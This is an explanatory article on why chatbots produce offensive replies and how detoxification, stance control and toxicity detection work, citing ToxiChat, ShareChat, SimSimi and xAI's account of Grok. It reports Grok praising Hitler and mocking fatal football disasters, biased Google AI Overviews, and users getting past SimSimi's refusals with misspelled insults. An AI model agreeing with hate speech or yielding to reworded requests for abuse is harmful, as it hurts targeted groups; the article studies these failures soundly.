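# Detoxifying chatbot replies: how conversational models produce offensive responses and how training reduces them

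## What an offensive reply is and how a chatbot writes one

A conversational model, or chatbot, is a program that reads a conversation and writes the next message. The conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message, is the *context*, and the message the chatbot writes is the *reply* (many papers write "response"). Since about 2015 researchers have built open-ended chatbots as neural networks that learn from large collections of human conversation, much of it from social media. These networks sometimes produce insulting or prejudiced text. The best-known early case is Tay, a bot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft took it offline 16 hours later, after it had begun to post racial slurs and personal attacks on its users (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). *Detoxification* is any change that developers make to a model's data, training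 or method of choosing words to make its output less offensive.

A chatbot can offend by writing its own insult or by agreeing with one the user wrote, and the same mechanism produces both kinds of reply. A reply that agrees with an insult may contain no offensive words.

### Writing a reply token by token

A chatbot of this kind is a language model: a system that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. To write a reply, the program splits the context into tokens and runs them through the network, which outputs one raw score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits $u_1, u_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

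$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one word, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

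The decoding method is the rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so the same context always yields the same reply. Beam search keeps several partial replies and returns the one with the best overall score. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so "that" comes up about one time in twelve. Dividing the logits by a number below one, called the temperature, makes the likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02.

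Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, traced a weakness of plain sampling to the tail of the distribution. Each of the tens of thousands of tokens there is very improbable, but together they are sampled often enough to derail a text. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With a threshold of 0.9, the toy vocabulary loses "that", because the other three words already add up to 0.92. Their probabilities rise to about 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. Top-k sampling also keeps only the top-ranked tokens, but always the same number of them.

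These cuts remove improbable words, but after a hostile message, a hostile word or an approving one may be among the most probable. Sampling also gives a chatbot a distribution of possible replies to each context, so a model that answers a message harmlessly nine times may insult someone on the tenth. Researchers therefore often draw several replies per context when they test a method. Qian and Yan (2023) draw ten in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*.

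### Learning from human conversations

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a context $c$ and a reply $r$ of $T$ tokens,

$$p(r \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

where $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the reply that come before position $t$. Training starts from contexts to which a person actually replied. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, took theirs from Reddit, where each comment in a chain can serve as the reply to the comments above it. Maximum-likelihood training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine its output, so that the human replies become as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the loss

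$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

which is also the loss that Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) give in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. At every position the network receives the person's real words up to that point, not its own earlier guesses.

Suppose the human reply is "Yeah, you're right", which is four tokens (counting the comma but not the end marker), and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004, and the loss, using natural logarithms, is about 5.5. A training step changes the parameters slightly to make these words more probable in this context. The formula depends only on the words of the context and the reply, not on their effect on a reader, so the calculation is the same for a kind reply and a vile one.

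*Perplexity* restates the loss as an average per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = p(r \mid c)^{-1/T}$$

In the example, perplexity is $0.004^{-1/4}$, or about 4, so the model's uncertainty is on average the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means less surprising text, and researchers use it as a rough sign of fluency. However, text that repeats itself in a loop can also have very low perplexity, as Holtzman and colleagues point out.

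Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, starting with pre-training on a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as a few thousand polite conversations. An alternative that takes less computation freezes the model's parameters and trains only a *prefix*, a short block of numbers placed before the input to steer the network's output. Qian and Yan's prefixes are tables of $M \times D$ numbers, where $M$ is the length of the prefix and $D$ is the width of the network's internal representations. In their plain form, these methods raise the probability of replies worth imitating. A *negative example* is a reply that the model should learn not to produce, so training on it must lower its probability. Roller and colleagues applied the same idea to single tokens to discourage phrases that their model overused.

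### The models that recur

Most methods for reducing offensive replies were developed on three models that are now outdated. DialoGPT, which Microsoft released in 2019, is based on the language model GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit, and detoxification experiments often start from its 345-million-parameter version. BlenderBot, which Facebook released in 2020 in sizes up to 9.4 billion parameters, was trained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples and then on a small set of conversations that paid workers held to demonstrate personality, knowledge and empathy. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, is a general text predictor that was not designed as a chatbot. To make it reply, *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) presented the context as a Reddit thread among several people and had the model predict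 the next turn.

In the study, DialoGPT and GPT-3 generated replies with nucleus sampling and BlenderBot used beam search, so comparing the three models' results is partly a comparison of decoding methods.

Assistants from 2025 and 2026 still generate text one token at a time from logits, but their developers add stages after pre-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe three. The first, instruction tuning, fine-tunes the model on requests paired with suitable responses. In the second, preference alignment, the model learns from pairs of responses to the same request to favour the chosen response over the rejected one, which serves as a kind of negative example. The third rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

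### Direct offence and contextual offence

A chatbot's reply can be offensive because of the message it answers, even when its own words are harmless. In an invented example, one user writes, "The new bus timetable is a mess," and the chatbot replies, "Yeah, you're right," which is inoffensive. Another user writes, "People from Milltown are too stupid to read a timetable," and the chatbot gives exactly the same reply, which now endorses an insult to a whole town.

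*Self-toxicity*, a term from Qian and Yan, is how offensive a reply is when read without its context. By that measure the two replies are identical and harmless, but they differ in what they support. A reply's *stance* is its position towards an earlier message. Baheti and colleagues label stance as agree, disagree or neutral in ToxiChat, their collection of annotated Reddit conversations. They count a message as offensive if it is toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a person or group, whether or not the writer intended it. A *contextual offence* is a reply that is harmless alone but offensive in its context, usually because it agrees with an offensive message.

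Other researchers make much the same distinction under other names. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) uses "Instigator (Tay) effect" for a system that generates harmful content itself and "Yea-Sayer (ELIZA) effect" for one that goes along with harmful content from the user. ELIZA was a 1960s program that used pattern matching to repeat users' sentences back to them in altered form, without any model of what the sentences meant. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) separates "utterance-level" from "context-sensitive" unsafety, and places a reply in the second category only if it is safe on its own.

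Sun and colleagues' catalogue also shows that a reply can be offensive in context without agreeing with the user. In one example, a user calls the chatbot a troll and it answers, "Aren't you?" The words are harmless on their own but rude in this context. A method that controls only stance would not prevent such a reply. The catalogue also includes replies that ignore a risk of suicide or give medical advice without being qualified to, but the problem with those is danger to the user, not offence.

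### Four combinations of context and stance

For the central case, support for an offensive message, Qian and Yan reduce the matter to two yes-or-no labels. The label $t_c$ is 1 if the user's message is offensive and 0 if it is not. The label $s_r$ is 1 if the reply supports that message and 0 if it does not. There are four combinations:

| Case | User's message | Reply | Stance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
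| 1 | harmless ($t_c=0$) | does not support it ($s_r=0$) | satisfied |
| 2 | harmless ($t_c=0$) | supports it ($s_r=1$) | satisfied |
| 3 | offensive ($t_c=1$) | does not support it ($s_r=0$) | satisfied |
| 4 | offensive ($t_c=1$) | supports it ($s_r=1$) | broken |

In reply to the complaint about the timetable, "I find it clearer than the old one" is Case 1 and "Yeah, you're right" is Case 2. In reply to the remark about Milltown, "That's unfair, the timetable confuses everyone" is Case 3 and "Yeah, you're right" is Case 4. Case 4 is the only case that breaks the rule and the only one in which the product $t_c s_r$ equals 1. A Case 3 reply doesn't have to contradict anyone. It can also ignore the insult and offer the departure times.

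The rule covers only the reply's stance. "No, you're the stupid one" belongs to Case 3 because it opposes the insult, but it is also an insult. Qian and Yan therefore use a separate label, $t_r$, for whether the reply itself is offensive. An acceptable reply needs both $t_r = 0$ and $t_c s_r = 0$.

The two labels leave out a lot of context. Dinan and colleagues stress that whether a message is offensive can depend on the listener and the culture, which a single 0 or 1 can't record. The scheme also covers only the reply's stance towards the user's latest message, whereas Baheti and colleagues record its stance towards every earlier comment in the thread. A chatbot could therefore agree with an insult from three turns before without the labels recording it, as long as it didn't support the latest message.

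### A target that depends on the context

Much of the earlier work on detoxification dealt with text continuation, in which a model receives the opening of a text and continues it. The goal is then low toxicity for every input, so a developer can set it in advance and push all outputs in one direction. This still works for self-toxicity in dialogue, because an insulting reply is unwelcome after any message. But the right stance depends on the message, since support is fine in Case 2 and wrong in Case 4.

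A fixed push makes a token less likely in every context. Suppose the model gives "Yeah" a probability of 0.4 as the first token after either of the two bus messages. Subtracting 3 from its logit cuts that to about 0.03 after the insult, as intended, but also after the complaint about the timetable, so the chatbot rarely agrees even when agreeing would be harmless. The correction therefore has to depend on the message.

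To apply the stance control only in offensive contexts, the system must detect whether a context is offensive. Annotators can supply this label, $t_c$, for the training data, but a live user's message comes without one. One design runs a classifier on each message first and turns on the stance control only when the classifier flags the message. If the classifier misses an insult, the chatbot may agree with the insult, and if it flags a harmless remark, the chatbot withholds agreement for no reason.

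The other route is to make the steering signal depend on the context. A prefix is more flexible than a fixed subtraction because the network processes it together with the user's message, so one prefix could in principle have different effects after different messages. The maximum-likelihood loss does not ensure this, because it uses the message and the reply but not the label $t_c$. Qian and Yan therefore add further terms to the loss, including a context contrastive loss that makes the steering signal differ between offensive and harmless contexts.

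## Why conversational models produce offensive replies

Maximum-likelihood training fits a model to replies that people wrote, so a well-fitted model should agree with an insult about as often as the people in its data did. Reddit users often agree with insults, and much of the offensive output of early chatbots comes from this pattern. But training is only part of the explanation, because the same trained model can produce harmless or offensive replies depending on what its developer and users ask it to do.

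### Copying the people who reply

Baheti and colleagues measured agreement with offensive comments in ToxiChat, a corpus of 2,000 Reddit threads from May to October 2019. They chose half of the threads at random. Because offensive comments are rare in a random sample, they chose the other half from threads whose last comment a classifier rated as probably offensive. In each half, 500 threads came from communities with a reputation for toxic content. DialoGPT and GPT-3 each generated a reply to every thread. Five crowd workers per thread judged whether each comment was offensive and its stance towards every earlier comment.

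A comment counted as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of the five workers thought so. This threshold is low, and the workers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators and is 0 at chance level and 1 when they always agree, was 0.42 for offensiveness and only 0.22 for stance. The combined labels seem more reliable than these figures suggest. Compared with an in-house annotator's careful labels for 40 threads, they had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, of 0.91 for offensiveness and 0.94 for stance.

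Human replies agreed with 41.62% of the offensive comments and 12.89% of the safe ones, a ratio of more than three to one. DialoGPT and GPT-3 reproduced this pattern in a weaker form, as both were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Incoherence may account for some of the difference between the models and humans, because a reply that makes no sense can hardly express agreement. The workers found about 25% of DialoGPT's replies and 12.5% of GPT-3's implausible in context.

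Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users hesitate to engage with an offensive comment unless they agree with it. For example, suppose 1,000 people read the remark that people from Milltown are too stupid to read a timetable, and 100 of them agree with it. If 30 of those 100 reply, and only 45 of the other 900 do, then 40% of the replies support the insult, although only 10% of the readers agree with it. The training data contain the 75 replies but nothing from the 925 people who didn't reply. A model that fits these data perfectly will agree with the insult 40% of the time. More data from the same site would not help, because the people who don't reply would still be missing.

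This explanation is a hypothesis, because nobody asked the silent readers what they thought. The way the threads were chosen may also have inflated the 42% figure. The workers labelled 90.7% of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment as offensive too, so choosing threads that end in an offensive comment could also favour threads that end in agreement with one. Baheti and colleagues also ran a larger, automated count over 5 million threads, and in each of the six months users agreed about three times as often with offensive comments as with safe ones. But the count relied on classifiers trained on ToxiChat itself, and these gave no confident stance label for about 27% of replies to offensive comments, compared with 9% for safe ones. The direction of the effect seems solid, but its size is much less certain.

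It is also hard to prove that the models learned the habit from Reddit, since the study did not include a version of DialoGPT trained on other data. BlenderBot offers a partial comparison because it was trained on Reddit and then on about 5,000 polite conversations. Two annotators judged its replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment and found 13.6% of the replies offensive, compared with 26.0% for DialoGPT. But BlenderBot agreed with the offensive comment more often, 26.0% of the time compared with 21.2% for DialoGPT. Many of its replies opened with a phrase like "I know right?" even though their tone was kind.

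The two models also differ in size and decoding method, so the politeness data may not fully explain the result. It is still a plausible cause, because conversations that demonstrate empathy probably contain a lot of agreement, and a model can learn from them to agree without learning when it shouldn't. Models can therefore learn contextual offence by imitating friendly data as well as hostile data.

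The annotators marked 26.0% of BlenderBot's replies as agreeing but only 13.6% as offensive, so they did not treat all agreement as offensive. In one thread, a user cursed the basketball player James Harden for "flopping", and BlenderBot replied that it didn't like him either, though he was a great player. The annotators marked this reply as agreeing but not offensive. A reply can agree with the complaint in a rude message without being rude itself, but the yes-or-no stance label $s_r$ doesn't record this distinction.

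### What a word filter leaves behind

If hostile training data is the problem, removing it is the obvious remedy. DialoGPT's developers used a simple filter that dropped threads containing offensive phrases before training. The offensive replies in ToxiChat give some idea of how much this filtering achieves. Baheti and colleagues searched them for profanity using a list of 378 words, phrases and patterns, and found it in 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies, 39.59% of GPT-3's and 66.47% of the Reddit users'.

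These percentages are shares of the offensive replies, so a low figure does not mean that a model rarely offends. Out of 2,000 replies, the workers found 179 of DialoGPT's offensive and 389 of GPT-3's. Of these, 6 from DialoGPT and 154 from GPT-3 were profane, which leaves 173 and 235 offensive replies that contain no word on the list. GPT-3 gave more than twice as many offensive replies as DialoGPT overall, but only about 1.4 times as many without a listed word. The filter seems to have removed the swearing and left most of the other offensive replies, although the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of filtering.

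Most of the remaining offence was direct. Both models aimed their offensive replies more at individuals and at women, whereas Reddit users also attacked many other groups. A personal attack can be made in ordinary words. In reply to a thread of abuse about a man called Blake, BlenderBot wrote "I hope he gets what's coming to him", and every word of that would pass a filter. Contextual offence is even harder to filter, because a list that blocked "Yeah, you're right" would also remove a large part of ordinary conversation.

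Word lists also flag harmless replies, because people swear without insulting anyone. In *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* (TechRadar, August 2026), Graham Barlow described a chat about an animated series in which ChatGPT used the f-word, before he had, to stress how awful a character's actions were. Colleagues and some Reddit users had noticed the same habit. This is an anecdote, but a profanity filter would delete such a sentence even though few people would call it an insult. Similarly, *Context and intent shape audience views on offensive language* (2026), a study by the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that viewers and listeners find discriminatory language more problematic than swearing.

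Another case from the same month involved discrimination without rude words. Google's AI Overviews are short answers that a language model generates above the search results. They are not strictly a chatbot, but the same kind of system produces the text. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, followed up a Reddit user's discovery by searching for "I'm alone with an African". The answer included advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice for an Indian. Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) reports that the suggestion for a Briton was a cup of tea. Google conceded that the results "aren't what they should be", according to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026).

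The advice to call for help would be sensible for a frightened person. It is offensive here because the question mentioned a nationality but no danger, and because the model suggested tea when the question named other nationalities. The user's message was harmless and the reply contained no insult, so an annotator who saw only this exchange could easily label it clean under both of Qian and Yan's conditions. The bias becomes visible when someone asks the same question about different groups and compares the answers.

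In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026), an information retrieval researcher, reproduced the AI Overview's warning for a Muslim but not for a Christian or a Hindu. Other users reported the warning for other religions and identities. Mitra thinks the answers vary with place, time and user, and possibly because Google samples from the model's output. Repeated queries for each group could distinguish a consistent bias from random variation, which one screenshot per group can't do.

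### Mirroring in deployed assistants

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, found that some link between hostile users and hostile replies remains in assistants that millions of people use, even though these have gone through several more stages of training than the research models DialoGPT and BlenderBot. Their corpus holds 142,808 conversations, with 660,293 turns, from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Users had made each conversation public through the platform's own sharing feature between April 2023 and October 2025, and the researchers found the URLs through the Internet Archive.

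Two automatic detectors, the open-source model Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service, scored the turns. Toxic turns were rare. Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user turns and 1.6% of model turns, while OpenAI's service flagged 2.9% and 3.2%. The detectors disagreed on which assistant was worst. Detoxify flagged Claude most often, at 6.4% of its turns, and OpenAI's service flagged Grok most often, at 6.3%. Claude's figure comes from only 946 conversations.

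To test for mirroring, Yan and colleagues separately averaged the toxicity scores of the user's turns and the model's turns in each conversation, then correlated the two averages within each platform. They report both Spearman's and Pearson's correlations. Spearman's compares rankings and equals 1 when ranking the conversations by user toxicity gives the same order as ranking them by model toxicity. Pearson's uses the scores themselves, so a few extreme conversations can strongly affect it.

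| Platform | Conversations | Detoxify, Spearman | Detoxify, Pearson | OpenAI, Spearman | OpenAI, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 101,989 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Claude | 946 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Grok | 14,380 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | 17,297 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

All the correlations are positive, and the samples are too large for chance to explain them. But they don't establish Yan and colleagues' conclusion that more toxic users "elicit" more toxic responses, though it may well be true.

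Part of the problem is that ranking 100,000 ChatGPT conversations by Detoxify score mostly compares harmless conversations with each other. The scores run from 0 to 1, and fewer than one model turn in fifty exceeded even the low cut-off of 0.1. Both sides of a chat about a murder mystery might score slightly above zero because they mention blood and killing, while both sides of a chat about spreadsheets might score lower. Shared vocabulary of this kind would produce a positive Spearman correlation even if no one insulted anyone. The ChatGPT row partly fits this explanation, since the Detoxify correlation drops from 0.66 to 0.30 when it is calculated from scores instead of ranks. With OpenAI's detector it drops only to 0.53, so the link is probably more than an artefact of harmless chats.

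Some of the correlation may come from users requesting toxic text. Somebody who asks for a villain's most vicious speech, or pastes in an abusive email and asks for a translation, may write a toxic request and get a toxic answer. Both conversations would strengthen the correlation, even though the assistant hasn't picked up the user's hostility in either. The averages for different kinds of toxicity are weak evidence that requests matter, since averages this small can depend on a few conversations. Model turns scored lower than user turns for threats (0.0006 against 0.0019) and for attacks on identity (0.0010 against 0.0021), but higher for obscenity (0.0136 against 0.0113). Explicit fiction written on request would be more likely to produce that pattern than a quarrel would.

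The averaging also removes the order of the turns. A conversation in which the model's rude answer angered the user would look the same in these data as one in which the user was rude first.

Finally, users chose which conversations to share. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people probably select conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, and they think this selection helps explain their low toxicity rates. In WildChat, an older corpus whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their logs, OpenAI's detector flagged 6.05% of user turns, about twice the rate in ShareChat. It is unclear how this selection changes the correlation. People might hide exchanges in which an assistant gave offensive replies, or they might post them because they are funny.

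The ShareChat analysis probably misses some mirroring as well. Its detectors score toxic wording, so a polite "Yeah, you're right" after a slur would barely raise the model's score. The analysis is therefore likely to overlook much of the agreement that ToxiChat was built to find, while also counting some toxic text that users requested. The corpus would allow a better test because Yan and colleagues sorted user messages by topic, with separate categories for fiction, translation, role play and small talk. The case for mirroring would be much stronger if the correlation held in small talk, where hardly anyone requests an insult, and if the user's hostile turn came before the model's.

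### Instructions and personas

Most assistants are given a *system prompt*, a set of instructions from the developer, before the user types anything. If $i$ stands for these instructions, the model's reply follows the distribution $p_\theta(r \mid i, c)$ instead of $p_\theta(r \mid c)$. Adding a few sentences to $i$ can change the probability of every word in every reply without changing the parameters $\theta$.

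Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly answers users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread online hate, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled it that evening and published an explanation a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

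According to xAI, an update on the night of 7 July accidentally restored old instructions for Grok, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI identified three harmful instructions by running ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time and compare the results. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI wrote that the instruction about tone made Grok prioritize consistency with earlier posts in a thread over answering responsibly, and that the three together caused it to reinforce leanings users had already shown, "including any hate speech in the same X thread".

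The instruction to match tone applied to every thread, with no exception for those where doing so would cause harm. In a thread of hate speech, following it means writing a Case 4 reply, one that supports an offensive message. In a thread of jokes or condolences, it would have done no harm and perhaps some good, since matching someone's tone is usually polite.

xAI's statement is the most direct evidence here that instructions can cause offensive replies, because xAI could change the instructions and watch what happened, whereas ToxiChat and ShareChat only record what models wrote. But xAI was explaining its own failure and had reason to blame a stray update rather than a deeper fault, and it gave no numbers from the ablations. Its explanation also doesn't fully fit Engadget's report that Grok sometimes brought up the Nazis without any prompting. Matching the tone of a thread can't explain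 those posts, though the line about not being afraid to offend might.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, points to another instruction, which xAI had published over the 4 July weekend, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". She thinks Grok's training and the material it gathers from other sources probably also contributed. The two accounts are compatible, because instructions can make antisemitic text more likely only if the model has already learned to write it from its training text.

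Besides giving orders, two of xAI's three lines describe a plain speaker who doesn't mind offending people and who talks like a human. Such a character is called a *persona*, and a model that receives one will write what that sort of speaker would be likely to write. If such speakers were often abusive in the model's training data, its replies will tend to be abusive too, even though no instruction asks for abuse. The Grok case can't show how much of the damage came from the persona rather than the order to match the thread, because the lines were in use at the same time.

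Even an ordinary persona can have this effect. GPT-3 produced 389 offensive replies in ToxiChat when its prompt cast it as a Reddit commenter. The same model might have produced quite a different number if the prompt had cast it as a librarian.

Users also write instructions, and a developer has much less control over those. After the July incident, xAI removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt. In March 2026, people on X found they could ask Grok for "vulgar" comments about rival football clubs. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reports that Grok falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died and for which police had wrongly blamed the fans. When an account with Celtic branding told Grok not to hold back about Rangers, Grok blamed that club for the 1971 Ibrox disaster. Liverpool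 and Manchester United complained to X, and the British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible".

These posts were public and about real deaths, so they hurt people who had not asked for them, whereas an insult requested in a private chat might offend nobody. A record of the exchange would look like mirroring, and a request filter would have had to recognise what the user wanted, however it was phrased. Sky Sports saw that some requests for "vulgar" comments got no response and suspected that xAI had blocked certain terms. If so, the block has the same weakness as DialoGPT's filter, because a user can reword the request.

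## How toxicity, stance and relevance are measured

Developers have to identify offensive replies when they label the training data and again when they test the trained chatbot. People can judge a few thousand replies, but the training data may contain hundreds of thousands, so a classifier usually labels them. Researchers often score the chatbot with the same classifier, so its errors affect both the training and the test results.

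Suppose a classifier wrongly labels "I know, right?" as neutral when it follows an insult. A developer who uses this classifier to select neutral replies for training will teach the chatbot to write "I know, right?" after insults. The classifier will also label these replies neutral, so the chatbot will seem to have improved.

This may have happened in Baheti and colleagues' experiments. They used classifiers trained on ToxiChat both to label about 250,000 Reddit threads for each experiment and to score the resulting chatbots. According to the stance classifier, one retrained version of DialoGPT agreed with 11.4% of offensive comments, down from 13.8% for the original. Human annotators found no improvement, putting the figures at 21.6% for the retrained version and 21.2% for the original. The share of offensive replies fell by 30% according to the classifier and by 12% according to the annotators.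 The annotators judged only 250 threads, half as many as the classifiers, so chance may explain part of the gap.

### How a classifier reads a reply

Baheti and colleagues compared classifiers that read one comment at a time with classifiers that read the whole thread. The first kind used BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, or lists of numbers. It splits a comment into tokens, adds a marker token at the start and computes a vector for each token based on that token and those around it. A final layer converts the marker's vector into two scores, called logits, which a softmax function turns into probabilities for "offensive" and "safe". Because the classifier receives only the comment, it can detect self-toxicity but not contextual offence. To classify stance, BERT reads the reply together with the earlier comment, but not the rest of the thread.

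The second kind used DialoGPT as a reader instead of a writer. It receives all the comments in order, with a marker after each. DialoGPT reads from left to right, so the vector $h_i$ at the marker after comment $i$ can reflect that comment and everything before it. A final layer turns $h_i$ into an offence label. To find the stance of comment $i$ towards an earlier comment $j$, the classifier joins four vectors into one,

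$$[\,h_i,\; h_j,\; h_i - h_j,\; h_i \odot h_j\,]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number, and converts the result into scores for "agree", "disagree" and "neutral".

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is a poor way to judge such classifiers because some labels are rare. In ToxiChat, neutral pairs of comments outnumber agreeing pairs by about ten to one and disagreeing pairs by about forty to one. A program that always answered "neutral" would be right almost 90% of the time. Researchers therefore report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged comments that really are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive comments that the classifier flags):

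$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a test set contains 100 offensive comments and a classifier flags 120 comments, 80 of them correctly, then precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. The offence classifiers had these F1 scores on ToxiChat's test threads:

| Classifier | All comments | First comments | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
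| BERT, one comment at a time | 0.608 | 0.598 | 0.610 |
| DialoGPT, whole thread | 0.691 | 0.737 | 0.674 |
| DialoGPT, whole thread, extra training data | 0.714 | 0.741 | 0.704 |

Much of DialoGPT's advantage over BERT probably comes from its earlier training on Reddit, because the advantage is largest for first comments, which have no earlier comments as context. Reading the whole thread also seems to help.

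The best offence classifier did worse on text that chatbots wrote. Its F1 was 0.673 on GPT-3's replies and 0.489 on DialoGPT's. Baheti and colleagues attribute this to replies that resemble natural language but make little sense. The scarcity of offensive replies may also contribute, because even a low rate of false alarms then reduces precision. The test set held 15% of the threads, so it probably contained fewer than 30 offensive DialoGPT replies, which makes 0.489 a rough estimate. The low score is still worrying because detoxification experiments use such classifiers to score chatbot replies.

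Stance is harder to classify. The best classifier's macro-F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores for the three labels, was 0.528. Its F1 was 0.916 for "neutral" but only 0.349 for "agree", the label needed to find most contextual offences. People can agree without repeating any of the other person's words, and a sarcastic "Oh really?" can express disagreement. To reduce errors in their training data, Baheti and colleagues kept only labels assigned with high confidence. Their thresholds gave a precision of at least 0.75, so up to a quarter of those labels could still be wrong.

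### How far annotators agree

People's judgements are the standard for these classifiers, and people also disagree. Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.42 for offence and 0.22 for stance in ToxiChat, corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often annotators disagree, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if they assigned the same mix of labels at random. Pairs of workers gave the same stance label 85.1% of the time, but because most labels were neutral, random labelling would have produced about 81% agreement, as implied by the alpha of 0.22. For offence, the workers agreed 82.8% of the time, compared with about 70% by chance.

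Alpha was lower for the chatbots' replies (0.32 for offence and 0.18 for stance) than for the comments people wrote (0.45 and 0.26). Baheti and colleagues think incoherent replies are the likely reason. Agreement also depends on how carefully annotators work. When two in-house annotators judged the later chatbots' replies, their Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two people, was 0.76 for offence and 0.74 for stance.

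### Misspelled insults

Users can also evade a detector deliberately, for example by writing "c0ward" for "coward". Song, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, looked for this in 6,254,261 pairs of messages and replies from SimSimi, a small-talk chatbot launched in 2002. SimSimi had refused to answer 319,059 of the messages. Users retried 26,930 of these with a slightly altered spelling, and 74% of those attempts got a real answer.

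Song and colleagues then trained a detector that should rely less on individual words. For each training text, they made a copy in which every word had a 30% chance of being hidden. An encoder turned text $i$ into a vector $z_i$ and its masked copy into $z_i^+$, and training minimised a contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}$$

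The function sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over the texts in the same training batch. The loss is small when a text lies close to its own masked copy and far from other texts. If the mask hides the insult, the encoder has to recognise the text's tone from the remaining words. Song and colleagues added this loss, with a weight of 0.15, to the usual loss for predicting the labels.

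The SimSimi logs had no labels, so for their main experiments Song and colleagues trained the detector on 30,588 comments from Wikipedia. They tested it on 10,000 user-labelled texts from a separate SimSimi collection. The detector's F1, averaged over offensive and harmless texts, was 0.711, compared with 0.645 for a similar detector without the contrastive loss. Its accuracy was 74.4%, slightly below the 74.6% that labelling every text harmless would have achieved.

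Song and colleagues disguised 30% of the words in the Wikipedia test set with typos and lookalike characters. The F1 of their new detector, which uses masking, fell by 4.5%, compared with 8.2% for the ordinary detector and 4.9% for an older contrastive method without masking. They found no significant difference between their F1 scores and the older method's, so the evidence that masking itself helps is weak. They call their detector context-aware, but the context it learns from the Wikipedia comments is the other words in the same comment. Because the comments are separate, it can't learn from them how a reply relates to the message before it, so it addresses disguised insults and not contextual offence.

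### Fluency, variety and relevance

Researchers measure the quality of replies as well as their toxicity, because a chatbot that answered every message with "I'm not sure about that" would rarely offend anyone but wouldn't be useful. The most common measures of quality are perplexity, the diversity score Distinct-n and human ratings.

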